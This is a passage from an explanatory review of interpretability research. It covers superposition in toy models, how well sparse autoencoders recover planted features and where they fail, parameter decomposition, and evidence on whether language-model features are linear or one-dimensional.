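Overlap also makes weights harder to interpret. In the WᵀW table for the pentagon that recovers a single feature at 1 exactly, each feature has a weight of 0.45 to its two neighbours and −1.17 to the other two features. These off-diagonal weights exist because five arrows had to fit into a plane. The features were independent, and the task was only to copy each one, but the table could be misread as a circuit in which each feature promotes its neighbours and suppresses the rest.

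In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) call these by-products interference weights. They describe their note as very preliminary and ask readers to treat it like remarks at a lab meeting. They point out that finding the right features isn't enough to understand a network, because many of the weights connecting those features may still be noise.

They give two main definitions of interference weights. One compares each weight with its value in an ideal network without superposition. The other measures how much the loss rises when a weight is set to zero, and counts the weight as interference if the loss doesn't rise.

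They also compared two training runs of a copying network with 100 features and 20 hidden dimensions, using different random seeds. The real weights were clearly positive in both runs, but the interference weights in one run were unrelated to those in the other. Earlier work at Anthropic had found a similar pattern in one-layer language models, which suggests that interference weights occur there too.

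In the copying network, the real weights are large enough to pick out by size, but that doesn't work in general. In a harder test, Olah and colleagues replaced the copying task with y = ReLU(Ax + v), where A is a random matrix with blocks of connected features and v is a constant offset. They represented 128 features in 16 dimensions. Some real weights were as small as the interference weights, so discarding small weights would have removed part of the computation. They had seen the same overlap in a language model, for a feature that responds to base64, a way of writing data as text.

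Testing weights one by one is too slow for large models, because two layers with 10 million features each have 100 trillion possible connections. Olah and colleagues therefore tried faster estimates, such as a weight's average effect on the feature it feeds into. Testing single weights also misses cases where several matter only in combination. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) instead ranks all the weights in a toy model of this kind, keeps only the top ones and measures the reduced network's loss. With the best ranking, this loss was lower than the original network's, so some of the removed weights had been increasing the loss.

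It matters for safety work whether researchers can ignore interference weights. These weights affect what a network does and may be one cause of adversarial examples. Olah and colleagues think analyses of a model's alignment can probably leave them out, but they are not fully convinced.

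## Recovering the planted features with a sparse autoencoder

The toy network compresses five features into two numbers. The exercise usually ends with the student training a second network, a sparse autoencoder (SAE), to find the five feature directions from those pairs of numbers, without using the original inputs or the toy network's weights.

### The architecture and the penalty

An SAE has more units than the layer it studies has dimensions. From each activation vector h it computes

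f = ReLU(Wₑ(h − b_d) + bₑ)

ĥ = W_d f + b_d

Each entry of f is the activity of one SAE unit, and the matching column of W_d is the direction that this unit adds to the reconstruction ĥ. The loss has two parts:

L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σⱼ fⱼ

The first part is the reconstruction error. The second, called an L1 penalty, is the total activity multiplied by λ. The code keeps the columns of W_d at length 1, since otherwise training could reduce the penalty just by shrinking the activities and lengthening the columns.

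The SAE needs the sparsity penalty to identify the five arrows, because good reconstruction takes only three well-spread units, which can reproduce every point in the plane. Suppose the arrows have length 1 and point to the corners of a regular pentagon, and the SAE has five evenly spaced units. An input with one feature at strength 1 needs a total activity of 1 if the units lie on the arrows, but 1.24 (two units at 0.62 each) if they lie halfway between them. The penalty is therefore lowest when the units match the arrows, as long as most inputs contain only one active feature.

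An SAE that has learned the feature directions can still misidentify which features are active on a given input. As in the earlier worked example, the non-neighbours A and C at 1 give the same activation vector as B alone at 0.62. The sparsity penalty favours less total activity, so the SAE reports B, with a total of 0.62, instead of A and C, with a total of 2. Five of the ten possible pairs in a pentagon are non-neighbours, so the SAE misreads half of the pairs. It undoes the overlap in the sense that it learns the directions from many examples, but some individual examples stay ambiguous.

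### Dead units and resampling

If the input to a unit's ReLU is negative on every example, the unit always outputs zero. Its weights then receive no gradient, so it stays "dead". In an SAE with exactly five units, one dead unit leaves at least one arrow without a unit of its own.

Resampling is the usual remedy for units that haven't fired recently. From time to time, the training code points each of these units at an activation vector that the SAE reconstructs badly. Missing a feature causes bad reconstructions, so the resampled unit often starts close to the missing feature's direction. In the standard exercise, every copy of the SAE eventually finds all five feature directions this way. A student who skips resampling may find only three or four and wrongly conclude that the toy network dropped a feature.

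### Scoring against the known answer

A common score is the mean max cosine similarity. For each planted arrow Wᵢ, it takes the cosine of the angle to the closest learned direction dⱼ, and then averages over the n features:

MMCS = (1/n) Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(Wᵢ, dⱼ)

In two dimensions, this score is high even when the learned directions are wrong. Five random directions average 0.79, and a pentagon at the worst possible rotation, halfway between the arrows, scores 0.81. A student should therefore plot the directions or require a score very close to 1. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, random directions are nearly perpendicular, so a high score is much stronger evidence that the autoencoder has recovered the features.

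The score is also unaffected by duplicates and doesn't measure when the units fire. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses two measures that address both problems. One pairs learned and planted directions one to one before averaging. The other is an F1 score, which is high only if a unit fires on most inputs that contain its feature and on few others.

### The first test with planted features

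Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge published the first version of this test in Conjecture's *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* in December 2022, a few months after the toy models paper. They generated artificial activations from random directions, with twice as many features as dimensions. The features differed in frequency, and their occurrences were correlated. They had thought an SAE might reconstruct the data well without finding the true directions, and were slightly surprised when it found them.

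The SAE recovered the planted features for values of λ across almost a factor of ten, and with up to eight times as many units as there were features. When λ was too small, however, reconstruction was good but recovery was poor, so reconstruction error was not a reliable measure of success.

They therefore looked for signs of success that they could check without knowing the true features, such as when dead units appear and whether SAEs of different sizes learn the same directions. These signs worked on the artificial data, but on a small six-layer language model, no dead units appeared even in the largest SAEs, and SAEs of different sizes often learned different directions. In a later comment on Conjecture's report, a co-author suspected that the language-model SAEs had trained for too short a time, and regretted publishing a tentative estimate of over 100,000 features in a model 256 units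 wide. Two projects in 2023 applied the method to language models with more success, and SAEs became a standard tool.

### Why the toy is a favourable test

Almost everything about the classroom version makes the SAE's task easier. The experimenter planted the features, which are sparse and independent and add up exactly, without noise. The student knows that there are five of them and can adjust λ until the answer comes out right. A researcher studying a language model has no list of the true features, and a complete one may not exist.

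Recovery can fail even when most of these advantages remain. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) planted 3,200 independent features in 100 dimensions, with 20 active on average. They gave each SAE the right number of units and of active units. One type, TopK, replaces the penalty with a fixed limit, keeping only the k largest activities on each input. When all features were equally frequent, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. The three other types recovered almost none, although they explained about 67% of the variance. BatchTopK, which applies the limit to a whole batch at once, found 3 of the 3,200. When frequencies varied widely, as they do in language, TopK recovered 43% and the others 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most frequent features.

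This is a hard problem because there were only 100 dimensions, and reading 20 active features out of 3,200 takes about that many by the compressed-sensing estimate k log(n/k), ignoring constants. But TopK succeeded, so the equal-frequency data contained enough information to find the directions.

Korznikov and colleagues also trained SAEs on real language models and compared them with restricted versions, in which they froze some weights at random values or kept them close to their random starting values. On an automatic test of interpretability, the restricted SAEs scored 0.87 and normal SAEs scored 0.90. On a test of editing the model's behaviour, the restricted SAEs scored 0.73 and normal SAEs scored 0.72. Such scores therefore can't replace checking an SAE against a model's true features, which aren't known for real language models. The results don't mean that normal SAEs learn nothing,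 because the restricted SAEs could still train their other weights.

### Features that come in combinations

Suppose each input shows one of two shapes and one of two colours. The toy network can store the two shapes as opposite directions on the horizontal axis and the two colours as opposite directions on the vertical axis. If shape and colour always have the same strength a, every activation vector lies on a diagonal. To reconstruct it, SAE units along the four planted directions need a total activity of 2a, while units along the diagonals need only 1.41a, so the SAE does better to learn "red circle" than to learn "red" and "circle" separately.

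It is hard to call this a mistake, because four features, one for each combination and each occurring alone, would produce exactly the same activations. The activations the SAE receives therefore don't determine which features were planted, and changing its loss can't add that information.

Varying the strengths isn't enough to favour the planted directions either. If the two strengths are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the activations fill a square, and exact reconstruction takes an average activity of 1 with the planted directions and 0.94 with the diagonals. The planted directions require less activity only if more than about 22% of inputs contain a shape without a colour or a colour without a shape. Even then, training may find a worse solution.

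### Features that form a hierarchy

A second kind of failure can occur without superposition. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) used four features at right angles in 50 dimensions and an SAE with four units. When the features were independent, the SAE recovered them perfectly. They then made one change, letting feature 1 occur only when feature 0 was also present, just as the word "short" occurs only among words that start with S.

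The unit for feature 0 now stopped firing whenever feature 1 was present. The unit for feature 1 had absorbed its parent, feature 0, and pointed along the sum of their two directions. This arrangement lowers the penalty, because an input containing both features requires a total activity of 2 with separate units but only 1.41 with one unit pointing along their sum. The single unit reconstructs that input just as well, and no input requires a separate direction for feature 1 because it never appears alone.

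Chanin and colleagues found the same failure in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of published ones. In one SAE for the model Gemma 2 2B, a unit seemed to detect words starting with S but did not fire on "short". A unit for the word "short" fired instead and carried some of the "starts with S" direction. When they removed that component from the "short" unit's direction, switching the unit off no longer significantly affected the model's ability to name the first letter. This matters for safety monitoring because a unit that appears to track deception could have similar gaps.

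The opposite can also happen, with a parent taking the place of its children. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, calculate when this pays. Each child is the parent's direction plus a part of its own, of squared length α², and the penalty is a price λ for every active unit. If k children are present, coding each one costs λk. Using a single parent unit costs λ plus an error of α²k. The parent is cheaper when

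λ ≥ α²k / (k − 1)

For α² = 0.5, the threshold is 1 with two children and 0.67 with four. With one child there is no threshold, because a parent unit doesn't reduce the loss. Zhang and colleagues found that the formula held within 15% in 30 artificial settings, but they were comparing calculated losses. Trained SAEs, which are a better test, followed the prediction closely in 12 of 16 settings.

One proposed fix is the Matryoshka SAE, which requires the first few units to reconstruct the input on their own, so that they learn the general features. In a toy hierarchy in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), its parent units kept firing alongside their children, while those of an ordinary SAE did not. But the requirement also mixes some of each child into the parent unit, because a lone unit that fires whenever the parent is present reconstructs best when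 it points along the average activation. If each child accompanies the parent 15% of the time, the best direction is the parent plus 0.15 of every child. *Feature Hedging* (2025) describes this mixing of correlated features in SAEs with too few units. One of its experiments uses a parent and three children, and initializes the SAE at the correct solution to show where training moves it.

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) combines these difficulties in one benchmark. It has 16,384 planted features in 768 dimensions, with unequal frequencies, correlations and hierarchies up to three levels below the top. The best SAE, a Matryoshka SAE, reached an F1 score of about 0.88. Simple classifiers trained with the correct labels reached 0.97 on the 4,096 most frequent features, so the data contained the information needed to detect them. The SAEs had only 4,096 units, which makes some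 mixing of features unavoidable. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose this size because they expect SAEs for language models to have too few units as well.

They call the benchmark a lower-bound test because an SAE that fails when every feature is a fixed direction is unlikely to work on a language model. Passing is much weaker evidence that an SAE will work on one, and the five-feature exercise is far easier to pass than the benchmark. So far, failures on toy models have carried over to language models better than successes have.

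### Recovered features that have no effect

*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, a July 2026 audit by the independent researcher Mohamed Abdessalem Bal, covers the whole exercise, from the toy network to the SAE. The main computation takes about three minutes on an ordinary processor, and anyone can rerun it and compare the results with the stored ones.

The audit begins by repeating the sparsity experiment with 20 hidden units and 20, 40, 80 or 160 equally important features, using three random seeds for each setting. With 20 features, each can have its own dimension, yet at a sparsity of 0.99 about 82% of features appeared to share dimensions. The training was too short, because rare features appear in few batches. Raising the number of steps from 1,500 to 8,000 gave every feature its own dimension. Students who work with very sparse data should also check whether longer training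 changes their results.

The results for more features need care, because Bal calculates feature dimensionality without rescaling Wᵢ to length 1 in the denominator. This makes no difference for arrows of length 1. But on dense data the network learns the linear solution, for which this calculation gives every feature a dimensionality of 1. The audit therefore reports that all 160 features have their own dimension in a layer with only 20.

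The numbers still show when the network leaves the linear solution. With 40 features, only 26% counted as having their own dimension at a sparsity of 0.3. With 80 or 160 features, all did at 0.3 and about half did at 0.6. At 0.8 and above, none did in any of the three cases. Superposition began at a higher sparsity with 80 features than with 40, contrary to a caption in the audit stating that more features per dimension bring it on at lower sparsity.

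At the most extreme setting, 160 features at a sparsity of 0.99, the audit found a packing that fitted none of its categories. Each feature had a dimensionality of about 0.08, low enough to count as dropped, but a squared length of about 1.40. Bal calls this "diffuse sharing" and leaves open whether it is a new regime. With the usual rescaling, the dimensionality is about 0.11, close to the 20/160 = 0.125 that each feature would get if all shared the space evenly. So this is probably ordinary superposition, with each feature overlapping slightly with many others instead of forming a small shape with a few. Liu and colleagues saw a similar even spread among the frequent features of their toy model.

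For the SAE test, Bal used the network mentioned earlier that dropped ten of its 32 features and kept 22 in 8 dimensions. The SAEs had 128 units, and a feature counted as recovered if its direction had an absolute cosine similarity of at least 0.90 with some unit's direction.

| SAE | Active units per input | Reconstruction error | Features recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, k = 4 | 4.0 | 0.0106 | 100% |
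| TopK, k = 6 | 6.0 | 0.0017 | 53% |
| TopK, k = 9 | 9.0 | 0.0006 | 23% |
| TopK, k = 13 | 12.9 | 0.0003 | 11% |
| L1 penalty, λ = 0.1 | 4.4 | 0.0143 | 77% |

The TopK SAE that reconstructed its inputs most accurately was the worst at recovering the planted features. With 13 active units in an 8-dimensional space, an SAE can reconstruct almost any input without using the right directions. The L1 penalty made activations too small. When Bal kept the same units active and adjusted only their activations to reduce the error, the activations rose by 22.5% on average in the L1 SAE and hardly changed in the TopK SAE.

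The audit's main test activates one feature at a time, switches off the SAE unit that matches it and measures how much the toy network's output for that feature falls. In the first run with k = 13, the matching unit never fired for 17 of the 22 features, so switching it off did nothing. The abstract wrongly describes these as 77% of the features that passed the recovery threshold, when only about 11% had passed it.

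A second run under stricter numerical controls gives a fairer figure. With k = 13, 18 of the 22 features passed the threshold, though the matching unit never fired for 3 of those 18. With k = 4, all 22 passed, though the matching unit never fired for 2 of them. The jump from 11% of features recovered to 82% (18 of 22) is much larger than the variation between seeds in the first experiment, so the results for k = 13 deserve little weight.

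The two silent matches with k = 4 are more informative, since their cosines were above 0.999. Both features belonged to antipodal pairs. Features 1 and 8, for example, pointed in opposite directions, and the closest SAE unit for both pointed along feature 1. Because of its ReLU, this unit fired for feature 1 and never for feature 8, so it can't be used to detect feature 8. It can still be used to steer feature 8, since forcing the unit to a negative value raised that feature's output with little effect on the others.

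Bal concludes that better training can't remove this problem, but much of it comes from ignoring the sign when matching. With a signed score, feature 8 would not be matched to a unit pointing the opposite way. It might instead be matched to a unit that has a slightly lower cosine but does fire for it. An easy addition to the exercise would be to present each recovered feature alone and check that its unit fires.

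The audit also covered a published SAE for GPT-2 small, using 83 hand-written concepts. Only 7 concepts passed a lower threshold of 0.5. One of those had a silent unit, but 7 concepts are too few to estimate a rate.

### Splitting the weights instead of the activations

Researchers also test parameter decomposition on the same toy model, where the right answer is known, but this method looks for the parts of the *weights* that handle each feature. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* writes the matrix W as a sum of rank-one matrices, each the product of a column vector and a row vector. In the toy model, the correct sum has one matrix per feature, containing that feature's column of W and zeros elsewhere.

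The method trains the pieces to add up to W while a small network predicts how much each piece matters for a given input, from 0 to 1. It then multiplies each piece by a random number between that prediction and 1, and the output must stay the same. A penalty pushes the predictions towards 0, so a piece can keep a low prediction only if shrinking it, alone or together with others, doesn't change the output.

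For five features in two dimensions, the method could use up to 20 pieces, but it used five and left the rest close to zero. The five pieces matched the columns of W in direction, with a cosine of 1.000, and in length to within about 1% on average. The method did equally well with 40 features in 10 dimensions. In another version, *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* inserted a matrix in the middle of the network that passes the two hidden numbers on unchanged. The method split this matrix into two pieces, the fewest possible. An SAE-like method could keep splitting such a step into finer parts as it gets more units.

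This test is even more favourable than the one for SAEs, because the method has access to the toy network's weights and original inputs, where every planted feature already has its own slot. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) later applies a successor of this method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. The older method removes random combinations of supposedly unimportant pieces, while the successor searches for the combination whose removal does the most harm. A language model has no planted columns to compare the pieces with, so the paper has to rely on indirect evidence, such as whether the output stays largely unchanged after these removals and whether editing a piece by hand changes the model as expected.

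## Whether a feature in a language model is a single direction

The toy network has to store each feature as one number along one direction, so citing the exercise as evidence that features in language models are single directions would be circular. The evidence has to come from language models, and researchers had to work out which claim they were testing before they could weigh that evidence.

### Two claims in one definition

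In Anthropic's July 2024 *Circuits Updates*, Chris Olah wrote that the definition of linearity he had published with Elhage and colleagues, in which features have directions and add up, "conflates two importantly different claims": that features behave linearly in the mathematical sense, and that each feature is one-dimensional, so a single number can describe it.

Olah gave two conditions for mathematical linearity. The first is composition as addition, meaning that the vector for two features together is the sum of their separate vectors. The second is intensity as scaling, meaning that a stronger feature has a longer vector in the same direction. Neither condition limits a feature to one dimension. For example, a colour feature could occupy a plane, with hue setting the vector's angle and strength setting its length.

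Olah expected most interpretability work to carry on with little change if some features have several dimensions, but he thought researchers would be "back to the drawing board" if features don't add and scale, because they would no longer know how to interpret weights. When feature vectors add, each feature contributes separately to a neuron's weighted sum, so researchers can study the contributions one at a time. Otherwise, the effect of one feature depends on which others are present.

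### Four features or one circle

A student can build a case in which both descriptions fit. Take a point on a circle at angle θ and give the toy network the positive and negative parts of its cosine and sine as four separate inputs:

x₁ = max(cos θ, 0) and x₂ = max(−cos θ, 0)

x₃ = max(sin θ, 0) and x₄ = max(−sin θ, 0)

With the arrows (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) and no biases, the hidden layer holds

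h = (x₁ − x₂, x₃ − x₄) = (cos θ, sin θ)

At 30 degrees the inputs are 0.87, 0, 0.50 and 0. The readouts before the ReLU are 0.87, −0.87, 0.50 and −0.50, and the ReLU turns the two negative ones into zeros, so the outputs match the inputs. They match at every other angle too, so the loss is exactly zero.

This is superposition by the exercise's measures. Four features share two dimensions as two antipodal pairs, and each has a feature dimensionality of 1/2. The features aren't even sparse, since each is active half the time. Sharing adds no error because the two features in a pair are never active together. The same is true of the anticorrelated features that Elhage and colleagues' networks placed opposite each other. But someone who knew where the data came from could just as well say that the network stores one two-dimensional variable in two dimensions, without superposition.

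The activations give no reason to prefer these four features either. Measuring the angle from a line tilted by 45 degrees changes the inputs for the same point to 0.97, 0, 0 and 0.26, and four arrows along the tilted axes store them equally well. Every tilt gives another list of four features but the same circle in the hidden layer.

Olah suggested looking for continuity. If a model places "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday, a continuous variable is the more natural description. Engels, Michaud and colleagues proposed a statistical test in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024). They call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift of its coordinates splits it into two parts that are statistically independent, or into parts that never occur together. Latitude and longitude are their example of the first kind, and a set of dog breeds with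 one direction per breed is an example of the second.

Points spread evenly around a circle pass neither test. The sine and cosine of the angle are uncorrelated but not independent, because a cosine of 1 forces the sine to be 0, and rotating the axes doesn't change this. The circle therefore counts as one irreducible two-dimensional feature. This classification depends on the data as well as the weights. If the angle took only the values 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, the same weights would represent four features that never occur together.

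### Circles in language models

Engels and colleagues looked for such features with SAEs. An SAE tends to cover a circle with many units that point in similar directions, so they grouped the SAE's directions by cosine similarity, reconstructed the activations from one group at a time and scored how irreducible each shape was. Among 1,000 groups from an SAE for GPT-2, the group for days of the week ranked 9th, the one for years of the twentieth century 15th and the one for months 28th. In each of them the tokens lay in order around a circle. The main direction of variation was usually the feature's intensity, so the whole shape was closer to a cone, as Olah's scaling condition implies for a circular feature.

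Finding a circle doesn't show that a model uses it, so Engels and colleagues asked three models questions such as what day comes two days after Monday, or what month comes four months after January.

| Model | Days correct (of 49) | Months correct (of 144) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |

GPT-2 has the circles but does no better than guessing, which would get about 7 and 12 answers right. For the other two models, Engels and colleagues fitted a circle to the activations on the day or month token. They then moved the activation to another day's place on the circle and set the rest of the activation to its average over all the prompts. In the early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the layer's entire activation with the one from a prompt about the other day.

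This is strong evidence that the plane containing the circle matters to the answer. It is weaker evidence for a single circular variable, because seven separate day features with directions in the same plane could also pass this test. Two other results favour the single variable. When Engels and colleagues moved the activation to points inside and outside the circle, where no day normally lies, Mistral's answer depended mainly on the angle. Also in Mistral, the activation for "very early on Monday" lay towards Sunday, and the one for "very late on Monday" lay towards Tuesday.

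Engels and colleagues found few other multidimensional features that anyone could interpret. They couldn't tell whether such features are rare, have more than two dimensions, or were missed by their method. They also came to agree with Olah about terminology, and changed the paper's title from *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear* to *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*. The circles lie in a plane, and nothing in the experiments suggests that they don't add to other features.

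### Curves that bend through extra dimensions

The circles are less flat than they look in a two-dimensional plot. *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) replots Mistral's days and months in three dimensions, where both loops also weave up and down. In this literature, a manifold is a smooth shape such as a curve or a surface. The paper reports similar loops for colours and for dates in a commercial text-embedding model, with the colours in the order of the colour wheel.

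GPT-2's representations of years form an open curve, and their order along it matches the calendar almost perfectly (a rank correlation above 0.99), but the spacing is uneven. Modell and colleagues got a good fit by placing each year by the logarithm of its distance from 2019, the year of GPT-2's release. On that scale, the ten years from 1989 to 1999 take up 4.6 times as much of the curve as those from 1900 to 1910. They tried this scale after equal spacing had failed, so the close fit (a correlation of 0.99) doesn't test a prediction made in advance.

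They suggest that the bends let the next layer compute more with a single weighted sum. Suppose a layer stores only a number z. A weighted sum of it can rise or fall with z, but it always peaks at one end of the range. If the layer also stores z², the weights 2c and −1 give

2cz − z² = c² − (z − c)²

which peaks at z = c. A neuron in the next layer can then respond to values near any chosen c. The price is a second dimension, in which the points (z, z²) lie on a curve.

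In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) traced a full computation that depends on such a curve. Some text, such as old email, starts a new line whenever the next word would pass a fixed width. A model that continues this text has to predict the line breaks, although it receives only a list of tokens. Claude 3.5 Haiku does this by tracking the number of characters since the last break.

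When Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations for each value of this count from 1 to 150, the averages formed a twisting curve, and capturing 95% of their variance took six dimensions. Yet a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of the activations fitted to predict some property, recovers the count with an R² of 0.985, where 1 is perfect. A good linear fit is weak evidence of a straight line, because even for points spread evenly along half a circle, the best linear readout of the angle has an R² of 0.986.

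Gurnee and colleagues give two reasons why a single direction would work badly for the model. First, to keep neighbouring counts a fixed distance apart, the vector for 150 would have to be about 150 times as long as the vector for 1. Second, the model has to compare the count with the line width. It does this in an attention head, the part of a transformer that matches information at one token with information at another. The head multiplies each of two vectors by a matrix, then takes the dot product of the results. If the count i and the width k were single numbers, the dot product would be proportional to i × k, which keeps growing rather than peaking where the two are close. If both lie on a circle, the dot product is the cosine of the angle between them, which peaks when they match. Rotating one circle slightly moves the peak to counts just short of the width. The head that the researchers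 studied does roughly this with its curves, and several heads with different offsets together estimate how many characters remain.

Two interventions support the account. Removing the six-dimensional subspace greatly increased the model's error only where the next token was a line break. Replacing the part of the activation inside that subspace with the average for a different count changed whether the model broke the line.

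Gurnee and colleagues first found the same count through ten features learned by a relative of the SAE. Each was active over a range of counts, and usually two were active at once. A researcher could therefore describe the representation as ten features or one curve, much as the student could describe four features or one circle. Gurnee and colleagues consider both descriptions valid. The feature method revealed the structure without anyone naming the variable in advance, but it split one quantity into many pieces. The curve made the computation easier to follow, but drawing it took a researcher a lot of time and required a known variable to arrange the data by, which is easy to get for a character count but hard for something like an emotion.

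### The Othello test

The circles and curves are evidence against the claim that features are one-dimensional. The claim that features add and scale has held up better. Its best-known test used Othello, a board game in which two players take turns placing black and white discs and flipping each other's. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) describes a small transformer that learned to predict legal moves from lists of earlier moves, without ever seeing a board. Probes with a hidden layer could recover the state of the board from the model's activations, while linear probes did poorly. Editing the activations to match a different board also changed the predicted moves, so the model seemed to use a nonlinear code for the board.

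Olah argued that the model might still represent a different set of features linearly. In a comment on Elhage and colleagues' paper, Neel Nanda described this as an informal prediction that went against the evidence at the time. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) then found those features in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*. The model, which plays both colours, records each disc as belonging to the current player or to the opponent.

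| Probe | Categories | Best accuracy in any layer |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Black, white, empty | 75.0% |
| With a hidden layer | Black, white, empty | 98.7% |
| Linear | Mine, yours, empty | 99.6% |

Always guessing the most common state for each square and move gives 61.8%.

Let s be 1 if a disc is "mine" and −1 if it is "yours", and let t be 1 when the current player is black and −1 when the current player is white. The disc is black exactly when s × t = 1. The first probe failed because a linear probe can add s and t but can't multiply them, so it can't recover the colour even if the activations contain both. A probe with a hidden layer can compute the product and so recover the colour.

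Nanda and colleagues also changed the model's representation of the board by adding the "mine" or "yours" direction to its activations. Across 1,000 test positions, the model then averaged 0.10 errors in predicting the legal moves on the altered board, compared with 2.72 without the edit. The older, more complicated editing method averaged 0.12. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, later recovered the board from seven other language models with up to 99% accuracy, though this is evidence more about whether models represent the board than about how they do so.

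The Othello result supports the claim that features add and scale, but it gives little evidence about how many dimensions they have. A linear probe tests for one property chosen in advance. Olah notes that each point on a curved feature has its own ray from the origin, so a probe for the value at that point would also find a direction.

Defending the hypothesis this way also carries a risk. Elhage and colleagues wrote that whether a representation is linear depends on what one takes the features to be, so a defender can answer any failed probe by proposing other features. Here the proposed features passed a demanding test, but often nobody runs one. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, separate a strong version, that all features are linear directions, from a weak one, that some are. A single counterexample can refute the strong version,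 but nothing can refute the weak one. They propose that any such claim should specify the model, layer, feature and data, since a direction that fits one set of texts may change in another. It should also specify whether the model uses the information or whether it can merely be read from the activations.

Their table includes findings from GPT-J and OLMo 7B, where a linear map takes countries to their capitals, but researchers found none that takes companies to their chief executives. The difference seems to track how often the pairs occur together in the training text. The table also lists the circular representations of days and months as counterexamples to the hypothesis, although they are linear by Olah's definition, so counting papers for and against the hypothesis means little until the definition is fixed.

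### Codes that break linearity

A real counterexample has to break addition or scaling. *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (Csordás, Manning and colleagues, 2024) describes one in small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one token at a time and keep a single running vector. Csordás and colleagues trained the networks to repeat sequences of up to nine tokens drawn from 30 symbols. The smallest networks stored a token in the same direction wherever it occurred and recorded its position in the size of the token's vector. They call this an onion representation, because the network has to peel off one layer to reach the next.

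In a miniature version, token a has the vector (1, 0) and token b has (0, 1). The vector of the first token in a sequence is scaled by 1, and that of the second by 0.1.

| Sequence | Stored vector |
|---|---|
| b, b | (0, 1.1) |
| b, a | (0.1, 1) |
| a, b | (1, 0.1) |
| a, a | (1.1, 0) |

All four vectors lie on one straight line, and the second token alternates between b and a going down the table, so no threshold on a weighted sum can separate the sequences that end in a from those that end in b. The network can still read the tokens in order by outputting the larger one, subtracting it and then reading what remains. The vectors still add, but their size doesn't represent a token's strength, because a smaller a means an a in a later position.

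Csordás and colleagues tried to change stored tokens in three ways to find out which code each network used. In the first two, they looked for a separate linear subspace for each position or for each pair of neighbouring tokens. In the third, they assumed an onion code. The table gives the share of edits that made the network output the intended sequence.

| Hidden units | One subspace per position | One subspace per pair | Onion |
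|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0% | 1% | 87% |
| 128 | 1% | 54% | 89% |
| 512 | 91% | 100% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 94% |

The onion edit works at every size, including in networks that clearly have linear subspaces, so its success alone is weak evidence of an onion code. Csordás and colleagues think the edit is flexible enough to imitate the linear code. The evidence for an onion code in the 64-unit networks is that both linear edits failed and that only probes that removed one token at a time could decode the sequence.

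Limited space probably explains the difference. A separate direction for each of 30 symbols in each of nine positions makes 270 directions, which is a lot to tell apart in 64 dimensions, whereas an onion representation needs only 30. But Csordás and colleagues acknowledge that the onion code suits a memory that the network reads in order and would work poorly as a general store. They didn't test for it in transformers.

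An appendix to Elhage and colleagues' paper describes a similar code that packs two numbers between 0 and 1 into one:

t = (⌊Zx⌋ + y) / Z

The brackets round down to a whole number. With Z = 10, the pair x = 0.37 and y = 0.52 becomes t = 0.352. The first decimal place gives x to within a tenth, and the remaining digits give y exactly. If the decoder estimates x as the middle of that range, its mean squared error is 1/1200, compared with 1/12 for a code that drops x. A network can only approximate the jumps, using steep slopes, but even a rough version with Z = 3 beat linear compression of the two numbers.

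Elhage and colleagues nevertheless expected codes like this to be rare. They point out that a neuron that matches a pattern in its input fires more strongly the better the match, which already gives a linear code. A code like t also needs extra layers to decode, and linear layers may generalise better to new combinations of features. Such a code is sensitive to noise, because an error of 0.01 in t shifts y by 0.1, and a layer in superposition always contains some interference.

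These arguments are strongest for features that many later neurons have to read. They are much weaker for a memory that a single component always reads in the same order, which is the kind of memory where Csordás and colleagues found the onion. Elhage and colleagues also thought that a compressed code would harm interpretability little if the model unpacks it before computing with it, because researchers could trace the unpacking like any other computation.

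### Why right angles depend on the inner product

The toy model explains interference by the angles between arrows. In a language model, the angle between two directions can be an accident of how the weights happen to be written down. Park, Choe and Veitch showed this for the last layer, and *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) restates the argument. The score of each possible next token is the dot product of a context vector ℓ and that token's vector g. Multiply every token vector by an invertible matrix M, and every context vector by the transpose of M's inverse:

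(M⁻ᵀℓ) · (Mg) = ℓ · g

Every score stays the same, and so does every prediction. The angles between the token vectors change.

If the earlier arrows (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) are the vectors of two tokens and the context vector is (1, 0), the scores are 1 and 0.6. The matrix with rows (1, −0.75) and (0, 1.25) turns the token vectors into (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are at right angles. Changing the context vector to (1, 0.6) to compensate keeps the scores at 1 and 0.6.

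Whether two concepts are perpendicular therefore depends on the choice of inner product, the rule for multiplying two vectors that defines lengths and angles. Park and colleagues chose one, which they called the causal inner product, that makes concepts perpendicular when they can vary freely of each other, such as a word's gender and its language. Lee and colleagues report that it worked for a range of concepts in LLaMA 2 7B. They also relay the serious criticism that random vectors in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular anyway, and that a standard rescaling of the space can make concept vectors nearly perpendicular even when the concepts cannot vary freely of each other. The theory also covers only the last layer, while most experiments with probes and added directions find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers.

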